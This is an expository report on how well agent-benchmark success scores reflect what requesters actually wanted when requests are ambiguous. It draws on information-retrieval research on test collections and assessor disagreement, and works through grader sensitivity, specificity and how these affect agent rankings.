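# Validating task-success metrics for agents when user intent is ambiguous

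## Success scores for agents and the test-collection method

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a request by acting on a computer. It clicks, types, runs commands and edits files until it reports that it has finished. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check at the end of each. An agent's success score is the share of tasks that pass the check. The check, or grader, applies a criterion that the benchmark's builders wrote beforehand. Its result can differ from the judgment of the requester, the person behind the request, and this is most likely when the request has more than one sensible reading.

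OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, includes the request "Make Times New Roman the default Font" in the word processor LibreOffice Writer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that opened the style settings and changed the default paragraph style of the open document. The grader checks a configuration file for Writer's program-wide default, which governs all future documents. That default had not changed, so the agent failed. The paper calls the agent's reading valid. That seems right, since someone with a half-written letter open might want to change the font only in that letter. Another OSWorld request asks for a note with the text "APP" on a slide. The agent attached a comment, but the grader required speaker notes. Both attempts scored zero, as would an agent that failed to find the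 menu.

### From a request to a leaderboard

*OmniStepBench* (2026) defines an agent task as six things: an instruction, the workspace as the agent finds it, a set of tools, a contract that lists the files the agent must produce, a scorer and a time limit. Each file in the contract has its own yes-or-no validity test φ, and the agent satisfies the contract only if every file exists and passes:

Sat = ∏ⱼ 1[file j exists] · φⱼ(file j)

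One missing or malformed file makes the whole product zero. The six parts leave out the requester's intent, meaning the outcome the requester wanted, including what the request left unsaid. *AM-Bench* (2026) does record intent. Its builders first specify each task's intended goal, context and constraints, then produce underspecified versions of the request that omit or blur something an agent needs to know. However, the builders invented that intent themselves, and no real requester needed the tasks done.

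*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the kinds of grader that different benchmarks use. SWE-bench gives the agent a reported problem in a real software project and grades the fix with unit tests, which are small programs that run the repaired code and compare its output with the expected output. OSWorld uses state matching, in which a script compares the machine's final state (a setting, a file or the open browser tab) with a stored one. WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, uses state matching, text matching and, for some tasks, an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether the agent did the job. Zhu and colleagues found faults in graders of all four kinds.

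Each run of a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, careful evaluators run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, and average that share over tasks. For example, if an agent attempts four tasks three times each and succeeds 3, 3, 1 and 1 times, its success score is 8/12, or 67%. A stricter score counts only the tasks that succeed on every run, here two of four, or 50%. A leaderboard can rank agents by either score.

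Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck on an agent's score, but not the effect of how the request is interpreted. An agent that changed the document's style in all three runs would be perfectly consistent but would score 0 out of 3 on the font task.

### The Cranfield method

Information retrieval, the study of search systems, has dealt with underspecified requests since the 1950s. In *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, Sanderson (2010) gives the example of someone who types "nuclear waste dumping" into an academic repository and probably wants several detailed documents from reputable sources, though the system receives only those three words. The field's standard method of scoring such systems is named after Cranfield in England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and his colleagues compared ways of indexing scientific papers.

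For the collection now known as Cranfield II, built in the early 1960s, Cleverdon's team selected about 200 recent papers and wrote to their authors. Each author wrote down the question that the paper addressed and rated the paper's references for relevance to it on a five-point scale. Students then checked all 1,400 documents in the collection against each of the 220-odd questions and sent the authors anything else that looked relevant. The person who supplied a question therefore also decided which documents answered it. Cleverdon kept the judging under central control because an earlier experiment had problems when two groups judged separately and interpreted the queries differently.

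A test collection consists of documents, topics (written statements of what somebody wants to know) and relevance judgments (stored decisions about which documents answer which topic). Anyone can run a new search system on it and compute a score without asking people for more judgments.

Large collections contain too many documents for assessors to check them all. TREC, a series of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, typically used 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics. It relied on pooling, which Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen had proposed in the 1970s. Every participating system returns a ranked list for each topic. The organisers merge the top of each list, usually the first 100 documents, and remove duplicates. Assessors judge only this pool, in an order that hides how the systems ranked the documents. Scoring then treats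 every document outside the pool as not relevant, according to the overview article *TREC* in *Communications of the ACM*. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) still describes pooling as the de facto standard for building test collections.

A TREC topic contains much more than a query. The title of Topic 200, "Impact of foreign textile imports on U.S. textile industry", is roughly what a person might type. The topic also includes a narrative for the assessor, which specifies that the impact may be positive or negative and that the textile industry includes buying raw materials, dyeing, weaving, marketing and research. The organisers also tried to have the person who wrote a topic judge its documents. This is the ideal, but in practice third parties do the judging, according to the lecture notes of Hagen, Potthast and Stein (2023), *Evaluation*.

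Most retrieval scores are based on precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. TREC's best-known measure, mean average precision, combines the two. Average precision for one topic is the sum of the precisions at the rank of each relevant document retrieved, divided by the number of relevant documents in the collection. For example, if a topic has three relevant documents and a system returns one at rank 1 and another at rank 4 but misses the third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, the missed document adds nothing, and the average precision is 1.5/3 = 0.5. A system's score is the mean over all topics, and systems are ranked by this score.

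In a talk, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Ellen Voorhees of NIST listed the assumptions behind the Cranfield tradition. It assumes that being on the right topic is close enough to being relevant, that the relevance of one document does not depend on the others, that all relevant documents are equally desirable, that the user's need does not change, and that the judgments are complete. It also assumes that a single set of judgments can represent all users. That last assumption matters most for ambiguous requests, and it was criticized early. Sanderson traces the objection to Verhoeff and colleagues, who pointed out that different people could well issue the same query and consider different documents relevant. They proposed ranking each document by the probability that users would accept it. Test collections continued to use one set of judgments, although everybody involved knew that assessors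 disagree.

### What corresponds to what

The parts of a test collection have fairly close counterparts in an agent benchmark.

| Retrieval | Agents |
|---|---|
| Topic | Task: the request, the starting workspace, the tools |
| Document | Trajectory (the record of the agent's observations and actions) and the final state it leaves |
| Relevance judgments | The grader's answer key: tests, stored states, rules |
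| Assessor | The person who wrote the check, or an LLM judge |
| A system's ranked lists for all topics | An agent's trajectories for all tasks |
| Mean average precision | Success score |

The test-collection method fits agents least well in its relevance judgments. Documents exist before any system searches them, so an assessor can judge them once and record the judgments. But an agent produces a new outcome on every run, so the grader has to judge outcomes that nobody has seen yet. Zhu and colleagues ask that the answer key for state matching include every state a successful agent could reach. This is the same completeness assumption that test collections make, and it is no easier to meet for agents.

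Retrieval evaluation counts an unjudged document as not relevant, and a state matcher likewise counts an unlisted final state as a failure. The document-level font change is in effect an unjudged document. But a retrieval pool draws its candidates from many different systems, and a person looks at each one, whereas a benchmark builder who writes down a single expected state before any agent has run has no pool. Pooling is the obvious method to borrow, since builders could collect the final states that a dozen agents produce and ask a person about each distinct one.

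Ambiguity is also a bigger problem for agents than for search engines. A search engine can put documents for both readings on the first page and get partial credit under either, but an agent usually has to choose one reading.

### Where the score can lose the intent

Errors can enter at four points between the user and the leaderboard: the request, the success criterion, the verdict and the user's own view of the result.

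A request may not express the user's intent, as with the font request. The success criterion may also fail to match the request, even when the request is clear. One OSWorld task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its grader accepts the document only if it contains exactly three chunks of text. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) says instructions should be specified well enough that meeting them implies passing the tests. This rule is sound, but it only ties the criterion to the request. *Good Benchmarks* also notes that an instruction "can be perfectly well specified and still wrong".

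The verdict can be wrong even when the criterion is reasonable, because the criterion may be applied unreliably. A test may pass or fail at random, or an LLM judge may overlook that the agent never saved the file. Zhu and colleagues use "outcome validity" to mean that a positive verdict coincides with real success, which covers both the criterion and the verdict. This definition depends on "real success" having a settled meaning, which it lacks for the font request until somebody asks the requester.

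Asking the requester can also mislead. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that users can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones, and that some cannot fully articulate what they want. Someone who sees Times New Roman on the screen may give the agent five stars, then discover a week later that new documents still open in the old font. This report therefore distinguishes a satisfaction rating, which is the score a person gives to an interaction, from intent satisfaction, which is whether the outcome is what the requester wanted, as judged by the requester once they know the facts.

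Outside observers can rarely tell what a user truly intended, so Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "gold" for judgments by a person who had the need and knows the subject. Cranfield II had such people, but a benchmark whose builders made up the requests does not, because nobody had the need behind them.

### A right value and a right order

A success score of 62% can support the claim that requesters would accept the agent's work on about 62% of such tasks. It can also support the claim that this agent satisfies requesters more often than one that scored 55%. The ranking is enough for an office choosing between two agents at the same price, but an office that wants to stop checking its agent's work needs the percentage itself to be accurate.

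Either claim can be true without the other. If the two agents really satisfy requesters 75% and 68% of the time, both scores are far from the true rates, but the order is right. If the true rates are 62% and 64%, the leader's score is exact, but the order is wrong.

Voorhees answers critics of Cranfield by arguing that test collections exist to compare systems, so differences between assessors matter only if they change the comparison. She calls the absolute score "not meaningful" because it changes with the assessor and can't be compared across collections. Agent benchmarks use the same method, but their developers don't always acknowledge these limits. People read a success score as the chance that the agent will do what they ask, and decades of evidence that retrieval system rankings are stable don't support that interpretation.

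### Measuring agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 pieces of agent work. They both accept 40 and both reject 30, so they agree on 70. Of the other 30, Ana alone accepts 10 and Ben alone accepts 20.

Overlap is the number of items both accept divided by the number at least one accepts: 40/(40 + 10 + 20) = 0.57. It excludes items that both reject.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects raw agreement for luck. Ana accepts 50% of the items and Ben 60%, so two people who accepted at those rates but at random would agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most there could be:

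κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Comparing kappa loosely with overlap is unwise. Suppose Ana and Ben instead judge 1,000 documents. Both accept 4, Ana alone accepts 1, Ben alone accepts 2, and neither accepts the remaining 993. Overlap is 4/7, again 0.57, while raw agreement is 99.7% and kappa is about 0.73. Retrieval resembles this second case because almost every document is irrelevant to almost every topic.

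Kendall's τ compares two rankings. It is the number of agent pairs that both rankings put in the same order (concordant) minus the number they put in opposite orders (discordant), divided by the total number of pairs. If the grader ranks four agents P, Q, R, S and the requesters rank them P, R, Q, S, five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Thomas and colleagues point to two weaknesses. τ does not reflect the size of a disagreement, and it counts a swap at the bottom the same as a swap at the top. If the requesters had instead ranked the agents Q, P, R, S, τ would still be 0.67, even though they and the grader would disagree about which agent is best.

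Two assessors, or two graders, can agree closely because they share a mistake, so measures of agreement don't show who is right. Sensitivity and specificity measure a grader against a standard, ideally the requesters' own informed verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. (In retrieval, sensitivity is called recall, and one minus specificity is called fallout.) Suppose requesters would accept 70 of 100 results. The grader passes 56 of those 70, a sensitivity of 0.80, and fails 24 of the other 30, a specificity of 0.80. It therefore passes 56 + 6 = 62 results, for a success score of 62%. The gap, defined as the success score minus the rate of intent satisfaction on the same tasks, is 62 − 70 = −8 percentage points.

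In general, if p is the true rate of intent satisfaction,

score = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

With the same grader, an agent that satisfies requesters on only 20% of tasks scores 32%, a gap of +12 points. At p = 50% the gap is zero, although one verdict in five is still wrong. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a grader is good, and the same grader can overstate the success of weak agents and understate that of strong ones.

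The agents are still ranked correctly if the grader's error rates are the same for every agent and its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The score then rises linearly with p, so the agent with the higher p gets the higher score. On requests like the one about the font, however, the grader's sensitivity is lower for an agent that tends to change the open document than for one that tends to change global settings. The two agents' scores then follow different lines, and the agent with the higher p can get the lower score.

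## How far judges disagree, and why system rankings mostly survive it

Voorhees's defence of the Cranfield method is that differences between assessors matter only when they change how search systems compare. This can be tested by checking whether a second person's judgments of the same documents put the systems in roughly the same order as the first person's. Researchers have run this test on and off since the 1960s.

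In 1968, Lesk and Salton published an early study of whether disagreement between judges changes system rankings, using 1,268 abstracts and 48 queries. The person who wrote each query and a subject expert judged the abstracts independently. They disagreed a lot, with an overlap of 0.30 according to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025). Lesk and Salton then scored three configurations of a search engine under different combinations of the paired judgments, and the configurations came out in the same order every time. This was not a severe test, since three configurations give only three pairs to compare. But according to Sanderson, Cleverdon got the same result on Cranfield II, and so did Burgin in 1992 on another collection with several sets of judgments, where the overlap was 0.49. Burgin also cited a work said to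 show that assessors changed the ranking, but Sanderson couldn't find that work.

Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, was still asking for "thorough, rigorous, and extensive tests" of when such variation affects performance measures. Voorhees (1998) ran one on TREC data and gave a longer account in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000).

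### The TREC-4 experiment

The experiment started from the 49 topics of the fourth TREC workshop (TREC-4). Each topic's author had already judged its pool of documents. Two secondary assessors from NIST, who had not written the topic, then judged documents from the same pool. NIST used 14 assessors in all. For each topic, the secondary assessors saw at most 200 of the documents the author had accepted and at most 200 of those the author had rejected, chosen at random when there were more. Voorhees dropped one topic because a secondary assessor found no relevant documents for it.

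Each of the remaining 48 topics had three sets of judgments, and any of the three could have been the official one if NIST had assigned its staff differently. Picking one set for each topic gives a full set of relevance judgments for the collection. There are 3⁴⁸ (about 8 × 10²²) possible combinations, so Voorhees sampled them. She also tried the union of the three sets for each topic (a document counts as relevant if anyone accepted it) and the intersection (it counts only if everyone did). For each full set of judgments, she computed every system's mean average precision, ranked the systems and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

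The assessors disagreed about as much as Lesk and Salton's had. The overlap with the topic's author was 0.421 for one group of secondary assessors and 0.494 for the other. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), which describes a small test collection judged by students, restates Voorhees's results in another form. If one assessor's verdicts count as the truth and another's accepted documents count as search results, precision is between 0.605 and 0.819. Recall is between 0.528 and 0.695, which means a trained assessor misses at least 30% of the documents a colleague would call relevant.

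The rankings barely changed. The mean τ was 0.938, according to NIST, which reports similar results for other query sets, measures and kinds of assessor. TREC-4 had 33 systems that searched the full collection, which makes 528 pairs, and at τ = 0.938 about 16 of those pairs change order. Voorhees later suggested treating rankings as equivalent when τ is at least 0.9, and many researchers adopted that threshold.

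The agreement figures were too high. Webber and colleagues (2012), in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, pointed out that the secondary assessors had seen 91.3% of the documents the author accepted but only 13.6% of those the author rejected. They therefore had few chances to accept a document the author had rejected, and the overlap measure counts such cases as disagreement.

Webber and colleagues estimate that, of 1,000 pooled documents, the topic author and one secondary assessor would both accept 42, the author alone would accept 40 and the secondary assessor alone 48, so the true overlap is 42/130 = 0.32. But the sample contains about 38 of the 42, 37 of the 40 and only 6 or 7 of the 48, which raises the measured overlap to 0.47. Averaging topic by topic instead, Webber and colleagues corrected Voorhees's overlap figures from 0.421 to 0.295 and from 0.494 to 0.350.

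Nobody corrected the τ of 0.938 in the same way, and it may also be somewhat too high. The secondary assessors could not add documents they never saw, so the alternative judgment sets were probably closer to the author's than they would have been with full re-judging. However, Voorhees also found similar rankings on TREC-6, where a participating team at the University of Waterloo supplied the alternative judgments. That team had judged documents while developing its own queries, and its overlap with the official assessors was only 0.328.

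### Why the order holds

Lesk and Salton found part of the explanation. Their judges disagreed mainly about documents that the search engine had ranked low, and most retrieval measures depend heavily on the top of the list. The top documents tended to be the most similar to the query, which made them easier to judge. Webber and colleagues found the same pattern in TREC-4. When one assessor accepted a document that many systems ranked highly, another almost always accepted it too, but for low-ranked documents the second assessor agreed only about half the time.

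Changing the assessor also tends to move all the systems' scores in the same direction. If the new assessor is stricter, every system loses credit for some documents, but the order changes little unless some systems lose many more than others. When Webber and colleagues simulated assessors who reversed verdicts at random, scores fell to half their true level or below, but the systems stayed in much the same order.

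Averaging over topics also helps keep system rankings stable. Suppose system A is really better than system B by 0.05 in average precision, and replacing the assessor changes the difference between them on any one topic by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. On a single topic, that can easily reverse their order. But if the changes on different topics are independent, the standard deviation of the mean change over n topics is 0.15/√n. With 48 topics that is 0.022, and a new set of assessors would put B ahead about once in a hundred tries. With eight topics it is 0.053, and B would come out ahead about one time in six.

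The last reason is that the systems submitted to a TREC workshop range from poor to excellent, so most pairs are far apart and almost any sensible set of judgments will order them correctly. Sanderson notes, from his work with Soboroff, that a wide range of scores makes a high τ more likely. A τ of 0.94 over 33 very unequal systems is therefore weak evidence that the judgments can separate the best two.

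*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when scores are averaged over fewer topics. Systems in the track took English queries and searched news articles in Chinese, Persian or Russian. An additional NIST assessor re-judged the pools for 12 topics in Chinese and eight in each of the other two languages. The overlap figures below are calculated from the paper's counts, treating the top two of its four grades as relevant. The τ column compares system rankings by nDCG@20, which gives more credit for more relevant documents and for placing them higher among the first 20 results.

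| Language | Topics re-judged | Ranked lists compared | Overlap | κ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 12 | 52 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 8 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Persian | 8 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

In Chinese and Russian, the assessors agreed more than Webber and colleagues' corrected figures for TREC-4 would suggest, yet the rankings were less stable. The likely reason is the small number of topics, which Lawrie and colleagues warn adds random variation. In Persian, the two assessors both accepted only 11 of the 126 documents that either accepted. A τ of 0.65 over 60 ranked lists means that about 310 of the 1,770 pairs, more than one in six, change order. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the order "may not change much" with a different assessor. That's fair for Chinese, but I would not say it of a ranking with that many reversals.

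Agent benchmarks have only some of this protection. They average over tasks, often more tasks than a TREC workshop has topics. Agents' scores also move together to some extent, because a stricter grader is stricter with every agent, although this fails when agents tend to choose different readings of a request. But agent benchmarks have no equivalent of the easy documents at the top of a list, because an agent delivers one outcome per task, and that outcome counts in full even if it's the kind that people disagree about. The wide gaps that steadied the TREC rankings are also missing when the top agents on a leaderboard, the ones readers look at, are a few points apart.

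### The scores themselves do change

This stability does not extend to the scores. Webber and colleagues estimate that in TREC-4 the topic authors accepted about 8.2% of the pooled documents, while one group of secondary assessors accepted 12.6%. A system that returned the whole pool would therefore have a precision of 8.2% under the first set of judgments and 12.6% under the second.

In her talk on the Cranfield tradition, Voorhees also noted that humans cannot reach the theoretical maximum of 1.0 for precision and recall. The figures above show why, since even someone who understood the topic perfectly, but in their own way, would score well below 1.0 against another person's judgments.

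An agent can score 100% on a benchmark with ambiguous tasks only by guessing which interpretation the writer of the answer key intended.

### Short queries without narratives

TREC-4 assessors worked from carefully written topics. Most requests to agents look more like search queries, so the experiment by Parry and colleagues is closer to the agent case. They re-judged the passage collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which has 43 queries from Bing's search logs. The queries average about eight words and have no description or narrative. The passages average about 30 words, and assessors grade them on a four-point scale from non-relevant to perfectly relevant.

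Eight retrieval academics served as secondary assessors, two for each query. They judged every passage that the original assessor had graded as at least related to the query, plus a sample of those graded non-relevant. They knew the passages had already been judged but did not see the grades. They could look up unfamiliar subjects, but only with a search engine chosen to keep them from coming across the original judgments.

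Agreement with the original assessor was very low on the four-point scale, with an overlap of 0.15. This looks worse beside Voorhees's figures than it is, because two people who both consider a passage relevant may still differ over whether it's "highly" or "perfectly" relevant. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not, the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, though kappa was only about 0.3, which is low. They also define overlap a little differently, as identical judgments divided by all judgments, so their figures can't be compared closely with the older ones.

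The system ranking held despite the disagreement. Recombining the three sets of judgments query by query, as Voorhees had done, gave a mean τ of 0.897. Using only the new assessors' judgments gave 0.879. Both values are just under the customary threshold of 0.9, even though the queries came with no context.

Despite that average, some systems moved a good deal. Older word-matching systems kept their places. Most of the unstable systems either used a large language model to reorder another system's results or were smaller models trained to imitate such a system. Across 10,000 recombined judgment sets, some pairs of a language-model ranker and another neural ranker often swapped places even though their scores were far apart. Systems based on GPT-4o dropped significantly in the ranking when they reordered results from BM25, a standard word-matching method, but were steadier when they started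 from a better list.

Parry and colleagues suspect that the field has been overfitting to one set of opinions. Researchers have used this collection for years to decide which models are good, then trained new models on the output of the winners, so a model may have learned the original assessors' preferences without ever seeing their grades. The evidence is only suggestive. Parry and colleagues think GPT-4o's result is most likely due to sensitivity to the order in which it receives the passages, and RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to be less sensitive to order, often moved up under the new judgments. But the mechanism is plausible, and agent developers who tune against the same public benchmark for a year run the same risk.

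Parry and colleagues also used the experiment to estimate how well a person can do. They turned the secondary assessors' grades into a ranking and scored it against the original judgments, as if the assessors were a search system. Averaging the two assessors' grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81, while the best current systems they considered reach 0.78 to 0.80. They suggest that a result above 0.81 might reflect a better fit to the original assessors' opinions rather than a better search engine.

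I would treat 0.81 as a ceiling for two people, since a larger panel might well predict the original assessor better. The figure also applies only to the first ten results. For recall among the first 100, the averaged assessors scored 0.86, and the language-model rankers were still at 0.67.

### What a narrative can fix

Because the queries came without narratives, Parry and colleagues asked the assessors to write their own. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined the sibling of someone with cerebral palsy, who wanted to know what to expect. The other assessor rejected nearly everything, having imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the specific connection between the two conditions. Their agreement on this query was close to chance. In a pilot, the query "dog day afternoon meaning" had caused trouble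 because it could refer to the phrase or the film.

Some disagreements were shallower. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both assessors wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to Paris. They largely agreed on what made a very good answer but disagreed about weak ones. One gave partial credit to passages that mentioned the cost of travel, while the other required a passage to say at least where the airport was in relation to Paris.

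In a further experiment, Parry and colleagues took three queries, with low, medium and high agreement, and fixed two narratives for each. Half of the assessors judged by one narrative and half by the other. Within the two groups, kappa was 24% and 46% higher on the medium-agreement query than on the low-agreement one. From the medium-agreement query to the high-agreement one, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other. In several cases, assessors given different narratives still agreed well with each other.

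Parry and colleagues conclude that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but that the wording of the query is the largest source of disagreement. The percentages support the second conclusion better than the first, because they show differences between queries, not how much agreement on the *same* query rises once everybody has the same narrative. With only three queries, it would be hard to say much about that anyway. The experiment does suggest that a hard query stays hard after somebody has written down what it means, because people then have to interpret the narrative too. Benchmark builders who add a paragraph of instructions should expect it to remove only some of the ambiguity.

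### Carelessness or a different reading

Two people can judge the same document differently because one was not paying attention, they understand the need differently, or they understand it the same way but one is stricter. Judges disagreed on the cerebral palsy query because they understood the need differently, and on the airport query mostly because some were stricter than others.

A benchmark builder can correct careless verdicts by checking more carefully or by taking a vote. But if judges disagree because they read the request differently, more checking won't resolve the disagreement, and a vote will pick the most popular reading, which may not be the requester's.

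Nobody knows how much of the disagreement each cause explains, as Webber and colleagues say directly. The strongest claim for carelessness comes from Grossman and Cormack, who re-examined disputed judgments from a TREC track on searching legal documents in 2011. They concluded that the great majority of errors were plain failures to follow the detailed guidelines. But the disputed judgments came from participants' appeals, and Webber and colleagues point out that participants appealed only when they thought the error was beyond argument. Such a sample will contain few honest differences of interpretation, however common those are. Another result in the same literature is that giving assessors more detailed instructions, the obvious remedy, did not reduce their errors.

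Chen and Karger instead treated each assessor's TREC-4 and TREC-6 judgments as a legitimate interpretation of the topic, and built a system that returned deliberately varied results. Sanderson reports that it retrieved more documents that satisfied at least one assessor. That shows treating the judgments this way is useful, though varied results would also help if some of the disagreement were noise.

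The causes of disagreement are hard to separate in practice. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) studied large-scale relevance labelling and found that labels varied with the time of day, the day of the week, fatigue, and anchoring (the pull of earlier examples on later judgments), and also because judges simply disagreed. They argue that calling all of this "error" is a mistake, because it follows from ordinary human psychology. An assessor who becomes stricter over a long afternoon is not exactly careless, but hasn't reinterpreted what the requester wants either. People also don't always agree with themselves. Voorhees lists changes in the same assessor's judgments over time as a known problem, and software maintainers sometimes reject patches that their projects had already merged.

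The NeuCLIR judgments give a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from small differences in degree. In Persian, 87% of all differences in grade were between the two lowest grades, "not relevant" and "not that valuable", compared with 66% in Russian and 41% in Chinese. These differences would disappear in a yes-or-no judgment that treats both grades as a no. But the Persian assessors still agreed on almost nothing after that merger, so a difference in strictness at the bottom of the scale can't fully explain their disagreement.

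### Topic authors, experts and outsiders

In most of these experiments, researchers assume that any competent assessor will do. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, tested this by comparing three kinds of judge: gold judges, who had written the topics and were experts in the task; silver judges, who were experts in the task but had not written the topics; and bronze judges, who had not written the topics and were not experts in the task.

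Agreement among the three groups was low, as usual. According to Sanderson, gold and silver judgments still ranked the systems similarly, but gold and bronze judgments ranked them differently. Yet the bronze judges were participants in the TREC track that supplied the data, and presumably wanted it to go well.

This seems to conflict with Parry and colleagues, whose eight academics were outsiders to every query and still came close to reproducing the official ranking. The difference in topics may explain this. Almost anyone can tell if a passage explains whether goldfish grow, but Bailey and colleagues' topics called for knowledge that the bronze judges lacked. If so, a stranger can stand in for the requester when a task needs only common knowledge, as can an expert when it is specialised.

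Agent benchmarks increasingly cover specialised work, and programmers often write the checks. A programmer who did not file the original request is a silver judge for a task in a code repository, but a bronze judge for one in accounting or hospital administration. The evidence that rankings stay stable when the judges change is weakest for bronze judges.

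## When judgment errors change which agent ranks higher

System rankings in the TREC experiments mostly stayed the same when the assessor changed, because the new assessor moved most systems' scores in the same direction. Agent rankings can be expected to be this stable only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for every agent.

### Errors that all agents share

Let s be the grader's sensitivity, c its specificity, p an agent's true rate of intent satisfaction and q its success score. The earlier formula for the score becomes

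q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)·p

An agent that never succeeds scores 1 − c. From there, each extra point of true success adds s + c − 1 points to the score. If two agents face the same s and c, the first term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

q₁ − q₂ = (s + c − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

A true difference of five points shrinks to four when s = c = 0.9 and to two when s = c = 0.7, but the better agent still scores higher. If s + c = 1, the grader passes good and bad work equally often, so the scores carry no information about which agent is better. If s + c < 1, the worse agent is expected to score higher.

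When judgment errors shrink the difference between two agents, they also make it harder to detect. The number of tasks needed to tell the agents apart is roughly proportional to 1/(s + c − 1)², so an evaluation whose grader has s = c = 0.7 needs about six times as many tasks as one with a perfect grader. Kendall's τ does not capture this effect. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) gives an example in which three search systems keep the same order under a cheaper set of judgments, so τ is perfect, but every statistically significant difference between them disappears.

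Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018), in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, derive the same equation for a search engine that returns one result per query. Of the retrieval measures, the one for this case is most like an agent's success score. They assume that each result has a settled relevance and that a careful "gold" judge can determine it. For an ambiguous request, only the requester could be that judge. They also point out that equal error rates only rescale the scores, while assessors of unequal accuracy can reverse the order of two systems.

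### Errors that differ between agents

Suppose one agent satisfies requesters on 60% of tasks and another satisfies them on 55%, and the grader is more lenient with the second.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of intent satisfaction | 60% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Good results passed, as a share of all tasks | 54% | 52.25% |
| Bad results passed, as a share of all tasks | 4% | 11.25% |
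| Observed score | 58% | 63.5% |

The better agent now trails by 5.5 points, although the grader is right on 90% of its tasks and 86% of the weaker agent's. The reversal comes mostly from failed tasks that the grader passes. If the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity on the weaker agent's tasks as on the better agent's, the weaker agent would have scored 54%. The grader's lower specificity on the weaker agent's tasks adds 6.75 points to that score, and its higher sensitivity adds 2.75.

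A much smaller difference is enough to erase the lead. If sensitivity is 0.90 for both agents, they tie when specificity is 0.90 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

Adding tasks doesn't correct a ranking reversed by judgment errors. On 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points if the agents' results were independent, so the worse agent's 5.5-point lead would pass an ordinary significance test.

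The same grader can have different error rates for different agents because s and c are averages over the outcomes that each agent produces. A test that checks only a report's format has low specificity for an agent that fails by writing well-formatted reports with wrong figures, and high specificity for one that fails by crashing halfway. Development can widen these differences through the kind of overfitting that Parry and colleagues suspected in search systems. If only one team tunes its agent against a benchmark's tests, that agent's remaining failures are more likely to pass them.

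An example from eBay shows how much can depend on whether errors are shared. Professional assessors judged the top three search results for samples of queries from January and February 2015. The share they found relevant rose from 62.6% to 63.9%, a significant increase under a standard test (p = 0.011). An in-house expert then rechecked 143 verdicts. The assessors had accepted 43 of the 59 results that the expert considered relevant (a sensitivity of 0.73) and rejected 67 of the other 84 (a specificity of 0.80). Once Goldberg and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in those two rates, the p-value was 0.841, and they concluded that the apparent evidence of a change was illusory.

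But their calculation lets the error rates vary independently between the two months, as they might if different people did the judging. With any error rates that were the same in both months, the rise would keep its sign and roughly its original significance. The recheck can't show whether the rates differed, because it gives one pair of rates for both months combined. The same problem arises when someone compares two agents using a grader validated on a mixture of their work. The validation gives the grader's average accuracy, but the ranking depends on whether the grader is equally accurate for both agents.

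### Strict and lenient assessors

*The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) simulated assessors who accepted too much, rejected too much, were lazy, or were so bored that they alternated between yes and no. The simulations used TREC's Million Query track, which had far more queries than an ordinary TREC collection and far fewer judgments for each. *Million Query Track 2008 Overview* (Allan, Aslam and colleagues) describes the track as partly an investigation of how best to evaluate search systems.

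Carterette and Soboroff found that assessor errors could greatly affect system rankings. In *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, Webber and colleagues report that lenient assessors disrupted the rankings while strict ones kept them stable. Goldberg and colleagues likewise report that pessimistic assessors gave the best results overall, even though systems scored lower under their judgments.

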